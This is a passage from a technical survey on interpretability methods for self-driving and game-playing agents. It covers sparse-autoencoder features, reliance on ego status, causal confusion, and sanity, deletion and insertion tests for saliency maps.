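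Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the layers after the patched component, so an analyst can't judge the estimate by looking at the component alone. In an earlier test on a language model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates were about twice the true effects and correlated only weakly with them. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), Wulff and Cangelosi tested two robot models by changing the written instruction rather than the image. The estimates closely tracked the exact results for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5.

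Nanda recommends using the estimate to choose which activations to test exactly. The serious error is then a false negative, because an important activation with a small estimate is never tested exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) reduce the overall error by testing a varied sample of components exactly and adding the sample's median error to the remaining estimates. On one language model, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to test the components with the largest estimates.

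### Splitting activations into features

Patching a single unit can be hard to interpret, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network learns more features than it has units, so the features have to share. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a list of features $z$, most of which are zero, and rebuilds the original from them:

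$$x \approx Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is the pattern of activations that one feature represents. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $Dz$, and a common design keeps only the $k$ largest features for each input.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard added sparse autoencoders to the path-scoring models GTRS and iPad, keeping the driving models' weights fixed. They placed each autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where the model has a separate list of activations for every candidate path, so a feature can be strong for one path and weak for another in the same scene.

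The autoencoder chosen for GTRS, from twelve that were trained, has 256 features, of which 64 can be active at once. Its individual features corresponded most closely to the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command. But with a quarter of the features active, each path's score still depends on many of them.

The scoring stage then receives the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, which changes how the model drives. The table shows the driving score on the NAVSIM benchmark for the five autoencoders of the chosen type:

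| Autoencoder in GTRS | Share of variation reproduced | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.524 |
| 64 features, 16 active | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 features, 32 active | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 features, 64 active (chosen) | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 features, 64 active | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 features, 128 active | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The chosen autoencoder lowered the driving score by about 5%. The last one raised it, so small errors in the rebuilt activations can change which path the model picks. The features therefore explain only GTRS with the autoencoder installed. An accident investigator would first have to check that the model picks the same path with and without it in the scene under investigation.

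### Naming the features

An autoencoder's features are unlabelled, so Motzkus and Bernhard looked for what was common to the scenes in which a feature was most active or contributed most to the score. They also grouped features that tended to be active together. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other road users, and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

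When they removed iPad's rear camera, none of the feature activations changed, and they found no measurable gradient from the model's prediction to that camera. A blank saliency map for the rear camera would therefore be correct.

An observer who names a feature from the scenes where it is strongest assumes that it means the same thing when it is weaker, and that they have picked the right common element. If the ten strongest scenes all show a white van at a junction, the feature could represent the van, the junction, or a large pale area near the centre of the image. Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge that not every feature has a clear meaning and that a complete dictionary is generally not feasible.

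### Tracing one feature back to the image

Motzkus and Bernhard use concept relevance propagation, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, to find which parts of the image influenced a feature. It divides the score of the chosen path among the features in proportion to each feature's activation multiplied by its weight. It then sets every share except one to zero and passes the remaining share backward to the camera pixels.

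Suppose a path has a score of 5, with 6 contributed by a "clear road" feature, 1 by a "car ahead" feature and −2 by a "left-turn markings" feature. An ordinary map would trace all three contributions back to the pixels together, and the clear road would probably dominate it. A map for the markings alone starts from the −2 and can show which pixels activated that feature, even though it lowered the path's score.

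The scene with yellow left-turn markings shows why this separation helps. The feature for the markings was highly active but counted against going straight, and the most active features in the scene were not the ones that contributed most to the path's score. Two other features both highlighted the car ahead. The model's input places two frames from different moments side by side, and each feature responded to the car in one of them. An ordinary heatmap would highlight both copies of the car without showing that the model represents them separately.

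Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these maps can be deceptive. A feature may represent the layout of a whole scene, or its lighting, colour or weather, none of which has a location that a heatmap can mark. Other features respond to everything except a certain object, but only when that object is present. A map for such a feature might highlight the road and buildings and leave the car dark, even though the feature activates only when the car is there. A feature may also depend mainly on the car's own speed, and then any bright patch in the image is misleading.

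The convolutional layers in GTRS also create overlapping signals in the backward pass, which can produce a bright area at the centre of the image and hide the real pattern. This is a particular problem for driving, because the car ahead and the road's vanishing point are often near the centre too. Comparing maps from many unrelated scenes and features would help, since a bright centre that appears in all of them is probably an artefact.

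### Connecting features to driving scores

To link features to GTRS's scoring heads, Motzkus and Bernhard drew up a shortlist with attribution patching. For a target of $q$ features, they kept the $2q$ with the largest estimates. They then measured the exact effect of each feature $i$ on each head $h$, using the feature's average $\bar z_i$ as the reference:

$$I_{h,i} = \text{average of } \left|f_h(z) - f_h(z^{\,i\leftarrow \bar z_i})\right|$$

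Because this formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score; only the gradient estimate does. The shortlist may be unnecessary here. Patching a feature leaves everything before the autoencoder unchanged, so only the scoring stage has to run again, and testing all 256 features exactly might be feasible.

In the last step, they kept a link between a feature and a head if its effect exceeded a set fraction of the strongest effect on that head. They applied the method to the "car ahead" features, using the ten scenes in which each was most active, and found links to every head. The strongest feature for a head always passes a relative threshold, however small its effect, so this result is not very surprising. The scenes were also extreme cases, so the links may be weaker in ordinary traffic.

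One of these features, number 58, influenced the traffic-light score, and Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this link to correlated training data. Patching is good evidence that the feature affected the score. But the conclusion that the model uses cars as a stand-in for traffic lights depends on whether the feature's name is accurate. If feature 58 also responds to red lights visible above the car, its influence on the traffic-light score could be appropriate. Removing the car from the image while keeping the light, and then removing the light while keeping the car, would help settle the question.

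### Switching features off

The researchers then set three features to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads. Zero is a more natural reference here than for an ordinary activation, because it means that the feature is off. NAVSIM scored the paths that the altered model chose, so the results don't rely on the model's own predictions:

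| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder only | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The overall score was also higher than the original GTRS's 0.524, and the model needed no retraining. The car became more cautious. It made less progress, but it collided less and left the drivable area less often.

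The experiment shows that the three features together affected the driving, but it gives little evidence of what they represent, and the paper doesn't name them. It is also weak evidence that they encoded a specific mistake. Changing only the size of the autoencoder moved the driving score between 0.418 and 0.552, a wider range than the 0.096 gained by switching the features off. Motzkus and Bernhard report no comparison with switching off three other features of similar influence, which would show whether the choice of features mattered.

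### Do the names predict behaviour?

Two later studies tested more directly whether features match their names. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models that both plan actions and predict how the scene will look. It measured how well the best single feature for cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights matched the location of those objects. The average F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.24 for a standard sparse autoencoder and 0.35 for the paper's own method, which treats a group of up to four directions as one feature and takes neighbouring image positions into account. Some of the mismatch may come from the reference labels, which automatic tools produced, but a feature called "car" is clearly only a rough guide to where the cars are.

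More accurate reconstruction did not guarantee more meaningful features either. One type of autoencoder reproduced the activations less accurately than the standard one, but its features matched the scene labels better overall.

Tao and colleagues also changed features in two scenes where one of the models planned a path that led to a collision. In one scene, strengthening part of a feature associated with the rear of cars made the car slow down and avoid a truck. In the other, removing a feature associated with roads prevented the collision. However, they found these edits by searching through scenes and settings, and the edits were about 10 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations. Such large changes show that the features can be used to control the car, but they are poor evidence of what the features do in normal driving.

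In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that respond to a hazard also cause braking. They built a planner that uses one front camera and trained an autoencoder on it. The autoencoder has 384 features, 24 of them active at a time. They edited camera images to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they increased each feature directly and measured the change in planned braking.

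Among the features that responded most to the edits, a feature's response and its effect on braking agreed in direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive but moderate. A feature that responds to a red light therefore often isn't one that makes the car stop.

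The scenes in which features are most active can be misleading in the same way. Feature 137, which ranked highest for controlling braking, increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. Yet it belonged to a group that the researchers had labelled "high-speed straight driving" based on the scenes where the group was most active.

Gagvani and colleagues also measured how much of the features' variation came from the camera image. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with six combinations of route and past motion. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining 67% came from the route and past motion alone, which a heatmap over the camera image can't show.

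## Influences that a map of the current image cannot show

A heatmap that ranks every region of the image correctly can still mislead readers about why a car acted. In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, most of the variation in the hidden features came from the route and past motion. A heatmap of that planner's camera image would have bright spots anyway, because of how programs draw heatmaps.

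### Scaling

Most programs rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 before display, as VisualBackProp does:

$$\tilde S_r = \frac{S_r - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

This removes all information about the size of the effect. Suppose an agent's steering output is 0.30 in two different frames:

| | Frame A | Frame B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering output | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Output with the camera blanked | 0.298 | 0.05 |
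| Change score of the lane marking | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Change score of a parked car | 0.0005 | 0.08 |
| Change score of the sky | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness of the marking, car and sky | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

The two maps look the same, although the whole image contributes only 0.002 to the steering in frame A. For an input with no measurable effect, such as an iPad's rear camera, the formula divides zero by zero or amplifies rounding errors into a visible pattern.

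A published map should come with the raw change in the output, in units such as degrees or metres, and a video should use the same colour scale in every frame. The map should also come with a measure of how much the output changes when the camera image is blanked. Because a black image is unfamiliar to the agent, it also helps to substitute frames from another drive at a similar speed. If neither test changes the output much, the bright spots on the map explain very little of it.

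### Speed, past motion and route

Few current planners rely on images alone. The model in *S2Planner* (2026) has three front cameras, but it also receives a driving command and the car's speed, acceleration and past positions, so the paper does not call it an image-only method. Researchers call data about the car's own motion "ego status".

An analyst can test these inputs the same way as image regions, by changing one and keeping everything else the same. If an agent at a junction turns left when the command is "left" and drives on when it is "straight", the command determined which path it took. A map might correctly highlight a gap in the oncoming traffic, but the gap mattered only because the command was to turn left.

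Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, altered the inputs of VAD, a planner that was then among the best on the nuScenes recordings. They compared its planned paths over the next three seconds with the human driver's:

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions | Paths that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
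| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

A small network given only ego status and the driving command, with no images, had an average error of 0.35 m. Li and colleagues explain this partly by noting that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right.

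Any planner needs the current speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds, so large errors at the wrong speed are not a fault in themselves. The small average effect of blanking the cameras is more worrying, but the images did matter. Without them, collisions rose by about 60% and contacts with the road's edge by half. Most of the driving was straight, so the average hides the scenes in which the planner needed the images.

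Li and colleagues also looked at the feature maps of their own simple planner. The strongest activations were usually ahead of the car when the planner had no ego status as input, but with ego status they were mostly close around the car and often behind it. The researchers suspect that the version with ego status had learned almost nothing useful from the images, yet its feature maps still had bright areas.

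Later work found similar problems on harder tests. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, gave VAD a false speed of zero. Its score fell from 81.2 to 51.5 on NAVSIM and from 44.4 to 14.6 on Bench2Drive, a simulator test in which the car's actions change what it sees next. They then built a planner with a separate branch that interprets the scene without ego status. This planner scored higher than VAD with and without the false speed. But on Bench2Drive the false speed lowered its score by 29.6 points, almost the same as VAD's 29.7, so the separate branch reduced the reliance on ego status less than the paper suggests.

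Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, asked how well a planner could score without seeing the current traffic. They started from the transformer planner in *Driving on Registers* and replaced its camera features with stored features from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. These memories contain the road layout but not the cars, pedestrians or signal colours of the moment. All three versions below also receive ego status and a command:

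| Visual input | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| None | 72.9 | 11.6 |

In most of the NAVSIM scenes where the memory version stopped at a crosswalk or red light, the ego status already showed that the car was braking, so the planner only had to keep braking. Bench2Drive routes start with the car stationary and last much longer, so the planner doesn't get this clue there.

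The experiment shows what information is enough for a good score. Because the memory version is a separately trained network, its score doesn't show that the camera version ignores traffic. But a planner can score almost as well on NAVSIM without seeing a red light, so a high score can't confirm a saliency map that highlights one.

In Alpamayo 1.5, the importance of the images depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the car's forward or sideways motion. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed one input at a time on 120 clips of unusual situations, such as roadworks and dense crowds. Removing the past-motion input changed how far ahead the car planned to travel about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. The influence of the images relative to past motion was much greater for sideways motion. A saliency map for steering and one for planned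 speed therefore each need their own measurement of how much blanking the cameras changes the output, even if both maps come from the same frame.

Cercola and colleagues also compared simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's visual features with an AUC of 0.998, yet 58.1% of the sampled paths hit it. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most paths slowed nearly to a stop, but too late. A saliency map of the planned speed could correctly highlight such an obstacle, because the obstacle made the car slow down, but it would omit the past motion that kept the planned speed too high.

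*CausalDriveBench* (2026) supports Manalu and colleagues' finding that written reasoning has little influence on the path. Inserting contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, left the paths nearly identical whenever images or past motion were available.

### Cues that fail when the agent drives

An agent can also rely on something in the image that merely accompanies the right action. In a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a network learns to drive from recordings that also show the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the lamp is on. It treats an effect of braking as the cause, an error known as causal confusion.

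Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss the error. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, the driver brakes during 20 consecutive frames, and the lamp reacts one frame late. An agent that copies the lamp is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 98% of the frames. When this agent drives the car itself, the lamp is off at the start, so the agent doesn't brake and the lamp never comes on.

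A map that highlights the lamp is faithful, but it doesn't show whether the agent would fail once the lamp stops tracking the right action. Consider two agents that brake when this score is above zero:

$$z = 2\,L + w\,P - 0.5$$

Two driving agents each brake when their braking score is above zero, and the score depends on whether a lamp is lit and whether a pedestrian is in the road. In a frame with both cues, the lamp's change score is 2 for both agents, while the pedestrian's is 0.4 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. After scaling, their saliency maps are almost identical. But when the pedestrian appears and the lamp is still off, the braking scores are −0.1 and 0.1, so only the second agent brakes. The second agent then never releases the brake, because its own braking keeps the lamp lit.

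De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of imitation-learning agents. In three Atari games, including Enduro, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Agents with and without the number had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations, and both kinds predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. Across the tasks, the agents that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the other agents or never played as well. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrations better than the other agents but played worse.

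In a driving experiment in the video game GTA V, an agent that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other agent. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

To find the harmful inputs, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then either ran the agent with different subsets and favoured those that led to the most reward, or asked an expert for the right action in situations where the subsets led to different actions. Both methods use evidence about the task itself, which a saliency map of the trained agent doesn't contain.

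Causal confusion is still a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists related cases, including agents that repeat their previous action and agents that learn from the speed input that a stopped car stays stopped. It notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of human gaze during training to steer agents away from misleading cues. This should also make the agents' maps look more human, so the maps are poor evidence that the method worked, and driving tests are needed.

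### Earlier frames and remembered plans

A single image doesn't show how fast another car is moving, so many agents receive several recent frames. In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) studied agents that choose an action from four stacked frames of simulated traffic. Their saliency method, Eigen-CAM, produces a single map for the whole stack. To get one map per frame, their program copies this one. A bright spot over a car therefore doesn't show whether the agent used the car's present position, an earlier one or the difference between them.

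Combining frames can even hide the car completely. Suppose the car ahead was 40 metres away in an older frame and is 30 metres away now, and the braking score is 0.1 for each metre the gap has closed, so it equals 1. Moving the car a metre further away raises the score by 0.1 in the older frame and lowers it by 0.1 in the current frame. A map that adds these effects together gives the car a value of zero because they cancel, although the car is the only reason for braking. Separate maps for each frame avoid this. In *The Game Imitation* (2017), such maps for a game-playing network highlighted one character mainly in recent frames and another mainly in older ones.

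Some agents also keep a memory that lasts longer than the stack of frames. Greydanus and colleagues measured this memory's influence on their Atari agents by shrinking its values by 1% and recording the change in the action scores. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball met the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

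A driving agent's memory can include its own plans. The planner in *MomADv2* (2026) stores earlier planning states and candidate paths, and uses them if they fit the current command. *Not All History Helps* (2026) warns that old plans can mislead when a car brakes, stops or starts again, because they reflect a speed trend that no longer applies. A car might therefore be driving too fast because of a plan it made a second ago, and nothing in the current image would explain it.

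The same difficulty arises when a manoeuvre is correct. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, the car starts to brake, and the pedestrian then disappears behind a van. A map of the next frame can't highlight the pedestrian, and it may highlight the van instead. Erasing the pedestrian from all earlier frames is a better test, but the recorded speed would still reflect the braking, and the NAVSIM results suggest that a planner may simply continue it. The analyst has to restart the scene in a simulator from a point before the pedestrian appears, and let the car's speed and the agent's memory develop without the pedestrian.

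Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mask generator to explain a sequence of actions instead of a single one. Apart from an optional term for the state value, it minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, d\big(a_t^{\text{masked}},\, a_t\big),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the agent's actions with and without the mask at time $t$, and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The method also works for agents with a memory. But the formula compares actions on the same series of observations, so it leaves out how a different action would have changed what the agent saw next.

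### Reasons with nothing to highlight

Blurring or removing objects can't show that an agent accelerates because the lane ahead is empty, so the analyst has to add a car. If the score for accelerating is 0.8 on the original image and 0.1 with a car inserted 20 metres ahead, that stretch of empty road has a change score of 0.7. Integrated gradients can show the same influence if the reference image is the same scene with the car inserted, because the two images then differ in the pixels of the empty lane.

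Samadi and colleagues automated the search for such additions. Their image generator takes the agent's four frames, the saliency map and a different action, and alters the frames so that the agent chooses that action. In one motorway scene where the agent had chosen to accelerate, the generator made it slow down by surrounding it with cars in every lane, and made it change to the left lane by blocking the lane ahead and the lane to the right. For the three motorway agents, 99–100% of the altered scenes produced the requested action.

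These edits suggest that the agent accelerated because the lanes were clear. They don't show that every lane had to be clear, since one car directly ahead might have been enough to slow it down. Adding the cars one at a time would show which lanes mattered.

The generator also depends on the saliency map. Its training penalises changes wherever the map is dark:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}} = \left\|(s - s') \odot (1 - m)\right\|_1$$

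Here $s$ and $s'$ are the original and altered frames and $m$ is the map. In the motorway test, adding this penalty reduced the share of altered pixels from 77% to 58%. But if the map is dark over an empty lane that influenced the action, the penalty makes the generator less likely to put a car there.

No method can test every absent object, because the list is endless. An empty road has no red light, ambulance or child, and the effect of adding one depends on where the analyst puts it. A car inserted 100 metres ahead may not affect the agent's action, while one inserted 20 metres ahead may make it stop. The analyst has to choose the object and its position to suit the question. If a car drove into a junction, for example, an investigator might add a red light or a vehicle approaching from the side.

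## Testing whether the maps can be trusted

Adding a red light to a recorded scene tests one explanation of one decision. Researchers also test the mapping methods themselves, checking whether a method's maps depend on what the network has learned and whether the highlighted regions control the network's output. Other studies test the conclusions people draw from the maps. A method can do well in one kind of test and badly in another.

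### Weight randomisation

A network's weights hold what it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to drive, so a map that described its learned behaviour should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test for saliency maps of image classifiers. They randomised the layers one by one, starting from the output, made a new map at each step and measured how similar it was to the original.

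Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially as the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. These last two kinds of map also resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. A crisp outline of a cyclist could therefore appear even if the network had learned nothing about cyclists. This weakens the evidence from the Gran Turismo maps, which were made with Guided Grad-CAM, although the test with blacked-out pixels gives them some independent support.

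With integrated gradients, the maps still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and the reference, and that difference contains the bird. But the signs of the scores became scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This change would be visible in a steering map that uses different colours for positive and negative scores, but might not be in a map of absolute values.

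In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted that map as an explanation. For a driving agent, the equivalent would be to train it on camera frames paired with steering commands from other frames.

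VisualBackProp would fail the first part of the weight test because it ignores the fully connected layers. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator would also pass, because it would produce a new pattern after every change.

Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, and trained one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. One likely reason for failures on single-object photographs is that there is little else to highlight, so even unrelated networks can produce similar maps. Street scenes contain many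 objects, so results from single-object photographs may not carry over to driving.

Current work often also checks whether a map depends on the target output. *READ* (2026), which presents a mapping method for video models, compares the maps for different classes on the same input. It also includes two control maps, one that always highlights the centre and one that is random. Neither depends on the weights or the class, so they serve as baselines for complete failure. The centre control would be particularly useful for driving, because the road ahead is usually near the middle of the frame.

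### A repair for the blur method

Huber and colleagues applied weight randomisation to agents playing Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. Each agent received the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels and output a Q-value for every action. They tested five methods that alter the image: RISE, SARFA, LIME, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and occlusion sensitivity, which slides a patch of one colour across the frame. They compared maps for 1,000 frames from each game, using three measures of similarity. They also compared the original map with the negative of each new map, so that a map that had only changed sign still counted as similar.

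Most of the methods passed. LIME scored badly on the measure that compares edges, probably because it divides the frame into the same segments before and after randomisation, which leaves the same borders in both maps.

A more serious fault of the blur method was that its maps depended little on the weights of the output layer, which turns hidden features into Q-values. Painting black circles instead of blurring made almost no difference, but changing the formula for the score did. The original score adds up the squared changes in all the outputs, while the repaired version measures only the change in the chosen action's Q-value.

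For example, suppose blurring a pedestrian changes one hidden feature by 3, and blurring a lane marking changes another by 3. Braking depends only on the first feature and steering only on the second. The original formula gives both regions a score of 4.5, half the square of 3. Both scores stay at 4.5 even if the weights are swapped so that braking depends on the lane marking. With the repaired formula, the scores for braking are 3 for the pedestrian and 0 for the marking before the swap, and 0 and 3 after it.

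### Deletion and insertion

A map that depends on the weights may still rank the regions wrongly. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of the ranking, deletion and insertion, which are the source of the scores reported for VisionMask. Deletion removes pixels from the image, and insertion restores them to a hidden image, starting with the highest-ranked pixels in both tests. The score is the area under the curve of the target output as pixels are removed or restored, so a good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

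Suppose a braking score is 0.90 for the full image and 0.10 for a blank one. The pedestrian contributes 0.70, the road 0.09, a parked van 0.01 and the sky nothing. One map ranks the regions in that order, and another ranks them in reverse:

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct order | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
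| Deletion, reverse order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Insertion, correct order | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Insertion, reverse order | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The test result depends only on how the map ranks regions by brightness, so a map that made the van almost as bright as the pedestrian would get the same result as one that left the van dark.

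Deletion and insertion catch different mistakes when cues interact. In the next table, the braking score is 1 or 0 and the image has four regions, two of which contain cues for braking. A good map ranks both cues first. A bad map ranks one cue first and the other last:

| Case | Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | Good | 0.375 | 0.875 |
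| Either cue is enough | Bad | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Both cues needed | Good | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Both cues needed | Bad | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The insertion test doesn't detect that a map has missed a second red light, because restoring the first is enough to make the agent brake. If the agent stops only when a parked van and an oncoming car are both present, the deletion test doesn't detect that the map has missed the car, because removing the van is enough to change the action. An analyst therefore needs both tests.

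Researchers disagree about whether deletion or insertion is the better test. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts from a black image. It also found that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps, such as those from RISE, on insertion. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) likewise found that insertion tended to favour broad maps, and advises against ranking methods by insertion alone. But in the Super Mario tests by Zuo and colleagues, RISE spread its saliency scores almost evenly across the image and still had the best deletion score of six methods.

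Small choices in the procedure also affect the scores. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the patch size, what replaces the patches, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. When a driving agent makes a mistake, the last choice determines whether the test measures confidence in the action the agent took or the one it should have taken.

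Vision-language models don't have a fixed list of class scores, so *Saliency-R1* (2026) measures the log-likelihood of the model's original answer instead. It removes 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels and scales the results between those for the original image and a blank one. In a vision-language-action model, this method would test a map of the written reasoning. Testing a map of the planned path would require a target such as planned speed, averaged over many samples, because Alpamayo 1's object rankings changed considerably from one random seed to the next.

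### Scoring edits with edits

Deletion and insertion tests are partly circular when the map comes from editing the image. If a method ranks pixels by painting them black, and the test does the same, the test largely repeats the measurement that produced the map. Huber and colleagues left out deletion for this reason, but their insertion results show the same problem.

They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. In one version black covered the hidden pixels, and in the other random noise did. They measured the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the full frame, and separately the action's advantage over the average of all actions. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

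| Method and edit used to make the map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patch | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patch | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circle | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

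The black patch gave the best Q-value result when the hidden pixels were black, but did worse than a random map when they were noise. A grey patch reversed both results. Some of these averages come from widely varying scores; the 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map scored slightly higher on advantage than every method in the main comparison when noise replaced the hidden pixels.

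The researchers had tried to avoid such a dependence by choosing settings for their combined performance with black and noise. They tested 4,918 combinations, within a limit of three seconds per map. Because they tuned the methods on the insertion test, the final scores probably also make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

In Pac-Man, painting an object black removes it from the scene, because the background is also black. Streets have no such background colour, so a deletion score computed with black patches would mostly measure how the driving agent responds to the patches themselves.

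The table also shows why action choice and state value require different methods. With black fill, SARFA performed best on advantage, while occlusion performed best on the Q-value, which includes the state value. None of the SARFA maps of Pac-Man that the researchers inspected highlighted the game score, but maps from the other methods often did. The score indicates how well the agent is doing but doesn't help it decide which way to turn. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to state their question first, then choose a method and settings that suit it.

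### Better controls

A simple control is to remove a random region of the same size as the highlighted one. *AnswerMap* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. If a map is faithful, removing the highlighted region should change a correct answer much more often than removing the random one. PilotNet's displacement test lacked such a control.

*AnswerMap* also asks the model to point at the object in question and checks whether the point falls on a bright part of the map. Agreement shows that the map matches the location the model gives. For a driving agent, this would be weaker evidence than a removal test, because a model can correctly point to a pedestrian without slowing down for them.

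Comparing scores from different scenes requires a further correction for how strongly the network detected the object. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tested maps for one pedestrian detector on two collections of street videos, PIE and JAAD. The deletion score depended on the strength of the original detection. An output that starts at 0.4 leaves less area under its curve than one that starts at 0.9, even if the map ranks the regions equally well. Among detections of equal strength, maps from a version of RISE still looked less faithful on PIE than on JAAD over the middle range. A good result on one set of roads is therefore not enough to approve a method for another. According to the study, these differences should not be read as safety margins.

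*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that even when a map gets a perfect score, the remaining pixels may produce the same output through a different internal process. For example, an agent might normally brake because it recognises a whole pedestrian, but brake for an isolated pair of legs because they resemble a post. The insertion test would count the legs as a success, but comparing the hidden features in the two runs could reveal the difference.

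### Testing the stories told from maps

Engineers usually use a saliency map to explain what the agent has learned, and that explanation can be wrong even if the map is right. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers justify such explanations for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Of the 90 papers they considered, 11 used saliency maps as evidence, and they collected 46 claims from those 11. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence.

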